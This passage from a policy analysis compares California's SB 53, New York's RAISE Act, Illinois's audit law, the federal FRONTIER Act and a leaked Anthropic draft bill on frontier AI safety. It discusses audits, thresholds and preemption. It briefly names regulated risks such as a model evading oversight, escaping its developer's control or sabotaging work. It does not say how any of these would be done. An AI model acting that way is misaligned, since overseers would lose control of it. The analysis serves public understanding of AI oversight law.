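| Models that count | All of a large developer's foundation models, unless it explains why one poses no material risk | Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Theft of model weights | Report every case | Report only if death or injury results |

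The last row is probably the strangest. If a foreign government stole a lab's most capable model, that clause would not require the lab to tell California until somebody was hurt.

The amendments also exempted good-faith statements from the ban on misleading the public, excluded harms from publicly available information, and barred cities and counties from setting their own rules for frontier models. The committee's list omits one deletion, a requirement in the July version that a lab tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached one of the lab's own danger thresholds. The September definition of a reportable incident does not include these crossings, so the state may learn of one only when the lab publishes its report on the model.

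As enacted, SB 53 does not require independent audits, though some summaries still say it does. A lab must describe its approach to using third parties and how far outside evaluators took part in testing a model, but it does not have to hire any. The July draft did require audits, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) and other news stories correctly reported at the time. Official papers can also mislead. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), from September, reprints a sponsors' letter that describes a rulemaking power for the Attorney General that lawmakers had just removed.

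The September version of SB 53 lowered the maximum penalty but raised the limits for lesser violations. The July version reserved its $10 million maximum for companies that repeatedly and knowingly endangered life. It capped penalties at $10,000 for an unknowing, harmless violation, with 30 days to fix a first offense, and at $100,000 for a knowing violation that endangered nobody. The September version allows up to $1 million for any violation, depending on severity, and has no grace period. CalChamber protested that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million. The bill also became stricter by explicitly requiring large developers to comply with their frameworks and by requiring smaller companies that train frontier models to publish a basic report on each one.

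### Who asked for the changes

Several of the deletions match requests that trade groups made publicly on July 16. CalChamber's representative told the committee that its members were "heavily concerned" about audits, since "no one understands this technology better than our own developers". She also asked for narrower definitions of catastrophic risk and safety incidents, and protection for companies that made good-faith mistakes. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the bill would cover every model a large company made, including small ones. It also criticized a requirement to disclose how far outsiders could reproduce a lab's risk assessments. All of these points were decided in industry's favor in September.

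The trade groups did not get everything they wanted. In September they were still asking for a 60-day right to correct violations, no special whistleblower rules for AI, and no duty to justify redactions.

It is harder to say whose request was decisive. A representative of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, told the September hearing that the final changes were negotiated with the governor's office and stakeholders, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener had lost one bill to a veto and said in July that he needed the administration on board. Newsom's staff could have demanded some of these deletions without prompting from companies.

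Keeping assessments of unreleased models confidential is plausibly justified by security, and the state still receives a summary, normally every three months. The case for deleting the audits is weaker. The usual objection was that too few qualified auditors existed, but the July draft had already addressed this by delaying the audits until 2030. CalChamber also argued that developers understand the technology best, which would count against outside inspection in almost any industry. The working group had no product to sell, and dropping the audits went against its advice.

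### Where the thresholds came from

SB 1047 took its 10^26 figure from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The bill repeated that phrase and copied the order's definition of a computing cluster, including the odd wording "transitively connected by data center networking" and the same cutoff for network speed. The order had been revoked by the time Wiener wrote SB 53's transparency rules, but the law kept the 10^26 figure.

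SB 53 dropped SB 1047's second test, a training cost of over $100 million. The EU's compute threshold, 10^25, is ten times lower than SB 53's. The working group thought that compute might work best as an easy first filter for deciding which companies deserved a closer look, and in July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded by adding a revenue test. Staff took the $100 million revenue figure from a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier, which they cited. About seven weeks later, the September amendments raised it to $500 million.

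Both thresholds could become outdated, because as training methods improve, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less compute. Under the July draft, the Attorney General could have updated the thresholds by regulation. Now the Department of Technology can only recommend a change, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to make it.

### SB 53 beside Anthropic's policy

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics. The table compares these topics with version 2.2 of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), which was in force when the legislature passed the bill.

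| What an SB 53 framework must describe | Did RSP version 2.2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Use of national, international and industry standards | Partly, mainly for security |
| Thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how the lab tests for them | Yes |
| Safeguards that follow from the test results | Yes |
| Review of tests and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Yes for release, less clearly for internal use |
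| Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Partly, through input from outside experts |
| When the lab updates its framework, and when a modified model needs new disclosures | Yes, with rules for changing the policy and for retesting models |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Yes |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Partly, through internal plans for emergencies |
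| Internal governance | Yes, including a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Risks from internal use, including a model that evades oversight | Partly, once a model could automate enough AI research |

Anthropic's policy fully covered five of the topics and touched on the rest. The same topics also appear in the Seoul commitments, so the overlap doesn't show that California copied Anthropic. Some of the wording may come from an older source. SB 53 requires labs to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against "internal or external parties". In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies had promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", including against insiders. The shared phrase is short, so it is only weak evidence of borrowing.

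SB 53's backers openly linked it to companies' existing commitments. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies with voluntary commitments and states that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The sponsors called the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Both had reason to say this, since a bill that only writes down existing practice is easier to sign, and they probably understated what was new.

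The law added several things that the companies' documents lacked:

- Civil penalties, which the Attorney General can seek if a lab breaks its own framework.
- Reports of critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- Legal protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic's policy had an internal channel for reporting violations, but a company can rewrite its own policy.
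- A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- A duty to publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification.

Anthropic's policy also went further than the law in places. SB 53 lets each lab choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and it contains nothing like the policy's promise to hold back a model. By the time the law took effect, Anthropic had also promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its main procedures, which is close to the audit requirement that California deleted.

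### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic endorsed the September version, writing that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other labs already followed. It also praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic's main argument was that without a law, labs might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to keep up with rivals, while a common disclosure rule would hold everyone to the same minimum.

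Anthropic also listed three ways the law should go further. It warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. Lawmakers had just weakened the bill by deleting provisions on the last two points. At least publicly, Anthropic was asking for more than it got, so it is an unlikely source of those deletions. It did not mention audits in its announcement.

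Anthropic was the only leading lab among the bill's registered supporters. Other supporters included labor unions, the University of California, Common Sense Media and many AI safety groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further.

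These critics mainly objected that the bill set duties by the size of the company rather than the danger of the model. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a very capable model, and quoted the working group's own caution against thresholds based on company size. SB 53 did depart from the working group's report on this point. But the objection fits poorly with worries about regulatory capture, because SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies and gives smaller ones a much shorter version of them.

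The other big labs were mostly quiet. In September the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, and he said he could not speak for them. OpenAI does not appear on either list. It had written to Newsom in August with a general proposal that California treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

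The final bill includes a limited version of that idea. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as a substitute for some of the state's rules, if the federal ones are at least as strict and are meant to address catastrophic risk. The timing fits OpenAI's request, but TechNet had also suggested in July that incident reporting might work better at the national level, so the clause could have had several sources.

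The final votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

### Once the law applied

Shortly before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control over them. It also describes how Anthropic sorts models into capability tiers, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said much of the framework evolved from what it had done for years. The company kept the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it.

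Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop labs from abandoning their safety commitments "quietly" as models improved or competition grew. This is accurate only about quiet changes, because a lab can still weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and its reasons. The law also covers only what the lab puts in the legal document, so it did not stop Anthropic from dropping the implied pause from the RSP two months later.

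### Can anyone check?

Critics object that the law lets labs write their own frameworks, test their own models and report the results without independent verification. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made this objection in its July analysis, while the bill still required audits, and compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. A lab can also reduce its legal risk by promising less, because the law sets no minimum for thresholds or safeguards.

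Defenders reply that the law makes a lab answerable for its promises. Adam Billen of Encode told the September hearing that many companies had committed to basic testing and transparency, and that SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to those commitments. A lab that ignores its framework, or lies about following it, risks a penalty. Bauer-Kahan put most weight on whistleblowers. She said bad actors would not identify themselves, but people inside the companies who wanted to keep the public safe could now come forward.

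This is a fair answer to the claim that SB 53 is empty, but it leaves enforcement dependent on insiders and accidents. The September amendments also made insider reporting weaker by removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, this leaves outside red-teamers and auditors with no protection under the law, and they are among the people most likely to notice that a lab has skipped a test. Resources are modest as well. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year under an earlier draft.

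An early public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI itself treated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior at that level and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI responded that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and said it was confident that it had complied.

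The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both its framework and its risk rating, so transparency did some of what its defenders had promised. But the dispute was about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written. The deleted audit clause would have addressed this problem, though not before 2030, by requiring auditors to report any part of a framework too unclear to show whether the company had complied.

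## New York and Illinois: copying California's law and adding audits

New York and Illinois have passed laws that reuse most of the text of California's SB 53. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on rewriting it. Illinois started from the California text and added the annual independent audit that California's lawmakers had deleted.

### New York's original bill

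Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had worked in the tech industry, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores traced the bill to the labs' 2023 White House commitments. He said the companies were not living up to the spirit of those commitments and were releasing models without the right checks or public safety cards. He sent the leading labs two drafts before introducing the bill, and some gave substantive comments. Californian venture capital groups did not comment, and Bores complained that they later spent heavily to kill the bill.

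New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) in June 2025. The bill covered any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on training compute. Before releasing a model, the company had to publish a "safety and security protocol", put safeguards in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

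This closely resembles a lab's safety framework, except that the bill set a standard for the contents. The protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by an AI acting on its own. A lab with a weak plan would arguably have broken the law even if it followed the plan fully. The bill also banned releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm, much as SB 1047 would have done.

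### How California's text replaced it

Trade groups opposed the bill outright. The R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), which several associations sent in May, argued that nobody had shown it would make AI safer. The associations also asked why lawmakers had exempted Empire AI, a computing project for the state's universities, if these models were so dangerous. That is a fair question, and the final law still has the exemption. In its June *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025), the internet trade association NetChoice complained of a patchwork of state rules and misplaced liability on developers. By Transformer's count, the American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against RAISE and other New York bills.

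After Newsom signed SB 53, opponents of RAISE could point to a milder law. A representative of Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, told The New York Times that the group wanted RAISE to look more like the California law, according to Dayen in The American Prospect. CalChamber and TechNet had opposed the California law until the end.

In New York, the governor can sign a bill on condition that lawmakers pass agreed changes afterwards. In December 2025, Governor Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the entire text of the RAISE Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what the legislature won back. The table follows the main provisions from the June bill to the final text in New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

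| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of models with an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Companies with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| What the safety document must describe | Protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | How the company "approaches" a list of topics | "In detail", how the company "handles" those topics |
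| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered above $5 million in compute | Not covered | Not covered |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The clause on smaller models was meant to cover companies such as DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models that way. The revenue test also leaves out well-funded labs that sell little or nothing yet.

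The legislators made small gains. "Handles" is firmer than "approaches", which might matter if a court had to decide whether a vague framework satisfied the law, but each lab still picks its own thresholds. The 72-hour deadline covers a narrower set of events than it did in June. The original bill would have required labs to report a theft of model weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Now, as in California, they must report such a theft only if somebody dies or is hurt.

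New York's most useful addition is probably a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the largest developers. The office can make rules and may require companies to report or publish more, whereas California's Department of Technology can only send recommendations to the legislature. But New York did not copy SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

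Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the rewritten one on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The rewritten act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Attorney General can seek fines from large developers that fail to publish required documents or report incidents, mislead the public, or break their own frameworks.

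### Why Hochul chose California's wording

Hochul justified the changes in her approval message by writing that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Berman and Oberfield (2025), *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. Her objection has some merit. The June bill relied on words like "reasonable" and "appropriately", and the Future of Privacy Forum also judged its protocol less prescriptive about governance than California's framework. The San Francisco Public Press, which was critical of the change, noted that the replacement was more than twice as long as the original. But vagueness in the original can't explain why the replacement lengthened a 72-hour deadline to 15 days or cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90%.

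She also wanted the states' laws to match. In a statement reported by Government Technology, she called the law part of a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Uniform laws are easier for companies to follow, but they also let whichever state legislates first largely settle the terms for the others. The concessions Wiener made to get SB 53 signed therefore reached New York without anyone having to negotiate them again.

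Both sides raised money for Hochul. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, held fundraisers for her, and Bores held one that raised $250,000. In the week her rewrite became public, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an ad attacking Bores over RAISE. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that one person who had seen the rewrite guessed that the super PAC had scared Hochul. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions.

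Tech:NYC's public request is the best evidence of influence, because the governor's proposal did what the group asked. But Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had preferred some of RAISE's language in negotiations, and the governor's version ignored those preferences. Industry pressure probably explains why the governor wanted a weaker bill, but its wording looks more like the work of officials who had a finished statute available and a December deadline.

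The copying shows in details such as the law's findings, which list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among AI's benefits to New Yorkers, though it is a more obvious priority for California. The findings also describe writing, following and publishing a safety framework as a best practice that the major developers adopted by choice, and give as the reason for a law that not all of them disclose enough. Bores had started from the labs' failure to keep their promises, but the final text starts from the practice they had established and makes it compulsory.

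Lapowsky writes that New York's copy of California's law is largely redundant, since the big labs already have these duties in California, and that its main effect is to let a second attorney general enforce them. That fairly described Hochul's first proposal, but the final law adds the shorter deadline and the new office. Bores told City & State that these additions proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling".

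### Illinois adds an auditor

On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment replacing the whole text of an older Illinois bill, SB 315. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists three more amendments by May 21, when the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5. The House passed it unchanged six days later, 110 to 0. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

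The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, mostly combines the earlier California and New York laws. Its ten framework topics and whistleblower protections match California's. Its 72-hour deadline, fines of $1 million and $3 million, and duty to register and disclose owners match New York's. Where those laws describe frameworks differently, Illinois used California's weaker verb, "approaches". Another Illinois bill with the same title, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, followed California closely and even proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute. Its synopsis mentions no audit.

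Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit, which neither California's nor New York's law does. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted material and must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the company's reasons for them, and assess its internal controls in detail. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. A company that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that violates its framework.

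### What the auditor measures against

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the company to write, publish and follow a framework and to report on new models. That section sets no danger thresholds or minimum safeguards, so on the points that matter most for safety, the auditor can only check the company against its own document. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which overstates them, because a lab could pass with a dangerous model if its framework allowed the release.

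Suppose a lab promises to run a trial with human volunteers before releasing any model that might help make a pathogen. If staff cut the trial short, the auditor can see that in the records and report a deviation that outsiders would never have found. If the lab had promised only to "consider" a trial, the auditor could check little more than whether it had done so.

The requirements refer to outside standards in two places, both weakly. The framework must describe how the company approaches incorporating national, international and industry standards. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these govern how the auditor works. The phrase comes from financial auditing, and AI safety has no settled equivalent of those standards, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the practice themselves.

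The company chooses and pays its auditor. The act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, forbids payment that depends on the result, and requires the auditor to have experience with people who know frontier model safety. The state does not accredit auditors, whereas SB 1047 would have created a division to do so. The act does not stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one after a year.

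### How the clause changed in ten days

The May 11 version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) had none of those rules on conflicts of interest and competence, so the bill became stricter on independence before it passed.

The final version is softer on almost everything else. Audits start in 2028 instead of 2027. The first version required the report to include "any identified instances of noncompliance", while the final one requires only material deviations. It also lets companies make auditors read documents on site and restrict their notes. The first version let the Attorney General see the audit report with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law", a phrase from New York's discarded June bill. The final act lets the company redact trade secrets and security details from the state's copy as well.

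Some of this is reasonable, since an auditor's laptop full of security documents would be a good target for thieves. LegiScan lists the amendments but not who asked for them, so it doesn't show whether any company sought the softer terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper. OpenAI had taken no public side on SB 53.

Their support is hard to interpret. Anthropic had already promised a roughly annual outside review of its main procedures, so the audit would add little to its existing commitments. It would also bind competitors that had made no such promise. But two leading labs were now backing an audit due two years sooner than the one California had dropped after trade groups objected.

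### Whether audits leave the company template behind

Critics had compared California's SB 53 to students grading their own exams. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported documents to independent verification. That is accurate for conduct, because outside auditors will check whether companies follow their safety frameworks, but the companies still write the frameworks.

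Audits may even make frameworks vaguer, because a company is much less likely to fail an audit over a loose promise than over a precise one. Publication partly counters this, since a company that weakens its framework must publicly justify the change, and readers will be able to compare the audit reports. But Illinois left out the duty to report unclear wording, which was in the clause California deleted. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an Illinois auditor could use internal records but would not have to report that the company's wording was unclear.

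The fines are small for companies this size, at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the duty begins. The published finding is probably the stronger penalty, at least for labs that sell to governments and banks.

According to Dougherty (2026), Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have set a de facto national standard, since the labs will not run separate systems for each state. Illinois will accept a federal law in place of its own act only if the federal law requires substantially equivalent audits, whereas New York's version of that clause covers only incident reports. A federal copy of SB 53, which does not require audits, would therefore leave the Illinois audit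 requirement in force unless Congress overrode the state law.

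## Federal bills in the United States and the companies' own drafts

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. With the state laws, it was hard to show that a lab's ideas had reached the lawmakers' text at all. Here the lab wrote bill text itself, and the question is whether lawmakers want it. So far they have mostly taken a different approach. By December 4 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals of their own. Unlike Anthropic's draft, none of them would override stronger state laws.

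### The House bill that came first

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

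The draft combined transparency and incident-reporting duties with whistleblower protections and a new kind of outside checker, the "independent verification organization" (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed. But Bullock (2026) still judged it harmful on balance in *Congress Should Do Something*, because it would override so much state law.

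The sponsors spent seven weeks on comments, narrowed the preemption clause and introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional press releases. The bill went to committee on July 23 as H.R. 9925. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters credited the improvements to "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" and did not mention companies. Sponsors have good reason to thank researchers rather than lobbyists, so this is weak evidence about who asked for what.

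The July 22 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from state law. It requires large developers to publish a framework covering nine topics, in the same order as California's ten. The bill splits one of California's topics in two and drops two others, the safeguards a lab applies and the risks of internal use. Later items still refer to "such mitigation", which looks like a leftover from the longer list. The annual audit follows Illinois's clause almost point for point, including the ban on results-based pay and the lab's right to restrict the auditor's note-taking. Illinois's governor had signed that clause into law sixteen days earlier. The labs' idea of a published framework therefore reached Congress through state statutes.

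The additions matter more. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks, which no state regulator does. Labs would have to report any theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

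California and New York had both removed that kind of judgment from their bills. The FRONTIER Act brought it back in a fairly mild form, since a lab that rejects the verifier's advice seems to face no fine if it files its response on time. The stronger remedy is an emergency order halting the model.

Oddly, the bill lets the Under Secretary raise its compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, even though better training methods would justify a lower one.

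### What Anthropic wrote

In June, Anthropic had published a set of policy proposals called the Advanced AI Framework. The company told Congress at the time not to block state AI rules without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). The October draft turned the framework into bill language.

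Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the draft's main terms. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a lab and its frontier models. The lab could pay its evaluator if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

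The government could then block the model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and threatened more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Politico, that list is shorter than the ones in the FRONTIER Act, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in Anthropic's own responsible scaling policy.

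Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could not order a model suspended on its own. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Commerce would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

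A hypothetical case shows the difference from the July version of the FRONTIER Act most clearly. An evaluator finds on a Friday that a model already on sale can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has until Monday to tell Commerce. Commerce then prepares a petition, and the model stays on sale until a judge acts.

Under the July bill the evaluator has the same 72 hours, but the Commerce Secretary can then serve an order that takes effect at once. The Secretary must warn the lab first unless they explain in writing why the danger is too imminent to wait. The lab has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule on it within 30. This first order lasts at most 45 days, during which a court can lift it only on constitutional grounds. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed, and a judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary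 or unlawful.

### The thresholds came from California

Anthropic took the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from state legislation. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the company had "pulled directly from existing standards in California law", in a statement that *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes. Anthropic's scaling policy contained no similar figures.

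But the numbers serve a different purpose in Anthropic's draft than in SB 53. SB 53 uses them to define which risks a lab has to write about, so setting them high does little harm, because a lab can still write about smaller dangers. In Anthropic's draft, they set the threshold below which the government may not step in, so it could not act even if a model were certain to kill 40 people.

The July FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds for its emergency orders, so objections to them apply to both bills. Mowshowitz argues that the thresholds were always a compromise and that recent AI incidents have changed what the public would accept. Cimino agreed that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

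### What the critics said

Hashim reports Bullock's complaint that evaluators would compete to offer labs the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, because they would need no license and have no standard to meet. Illinois's audit has a similar weakness. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by licensing verifiers and letting the government revoke the license of any that are not independent of the industry.

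Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the court to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also argued that the preemption clause would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, which would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today.

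Anthropic defended the draft on that last point by saying it preserved state common law on liability. That helps people who sue after a disaster, but it doesn't address Calvin's worry about preventing one.

Hashim called the bill rigid. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and without state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic itself had asked for rules that could be updated.

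The court procedure is more consistent with Anthropic's past requests, since Anthropic had also sought limits on pre-harm enforcement in SB 1047.

Anthropic has reason to fear misuse of a power to halt models. Hashim describes it as a target of "a capricious executive branch," and the July FRONTIER Act would give that power to a presidential appointee and keep courts from intervening for up to 45 days. Both texts try to prevent ad hoc action. The July bill does so by making its own procedure the only one that any official, including the president, may use to halt a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

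Mowshowitz and Anthropic disagree over whether a model should stay online while an order to halt it is disputed. Mowshowitz accepts that officials could abuse the power, or threaten to, but says the government already halts models informally, citing what happened to Anthropic's Fable 5. He wants a formal order that takes effect immediately and can be challenged quickly in court afterwards, since some mistakes with frontier AI are irreversible. That seems the better design, because it would limit abuse almost as well as Anthropic's version and keep a dangerous model offline during the challenge.

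### Where the critics preferred Anthropic's text

Hashim thought the draft was too weak and wanted Anthropic to withdraw its support, but he found parts of it better than the July FRONTIER Act. He praised its provisions on labs' security protocols and how it handled two dangers, a model escaping containment and AI automating AI research. Anthropic's own policy had covered both dangers for years, and the company made its filing on automated AI research in November, about three weeks after the leak.

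These clauses reflect Anthropic's expertise and did it little political harm. The clauses that drew the anger determine who can overrule a lab, and a lab has a stake in that question however much it knows.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told Politico that the bill represented its published framework, which it had been advocating to federal and state lawmakers since June. Cimino added that policymakers had wanted to see the ideas in bill form, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices already working on the subject. He said the bill left out some things the company wanted, partly because newer ideas, such as chief executive Dario Amodei's on pacing AI development, were not yet ready to be written as legislation.

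He compared the court procedure for blocking models to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He conceded that the bar could not be "so high that the power never gets used when it's needed".

He conceded the most on preemption. He said Anthropic would rewrite the clause to make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also defended having a clause at all, because some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left states free to regulate. This is probably true, but it is an argument for accepting preemption in exchange for a strong federal standard, and Mowshowitz replied that the draft did not contain one.

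On December 7, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the document himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

Legislative offices often ask outsiders for draft language, and a lab that answers is doing nothing improper. The problem is that the public normally sees little of the exchange. If Politico had not obtained the draft and a later bill had used the same court procedure, the procedure would have looked like the sponsors' own work.

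### Three bills in December

After a summer of incidents with AI agents and public warnings from lab employees, the Senate began work on its own AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a negotiators' draft from mid-September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and preempt state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking that the government and "not AI companies" set binding safety standards and that Congress leave strong state laws alone (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

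By early December, lawmakers had moved far toward the second request and partway toward the first. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It keeps the independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards, so it leaves the most to the labs' own documents. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

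The MONITOR Act, written by Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require approval before a lab could release an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the testing. Lab employees had suggested licensing in 2023, but none of the labs' frameworks contained anything like it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, its source is government practice rather than the labs' frameworks.

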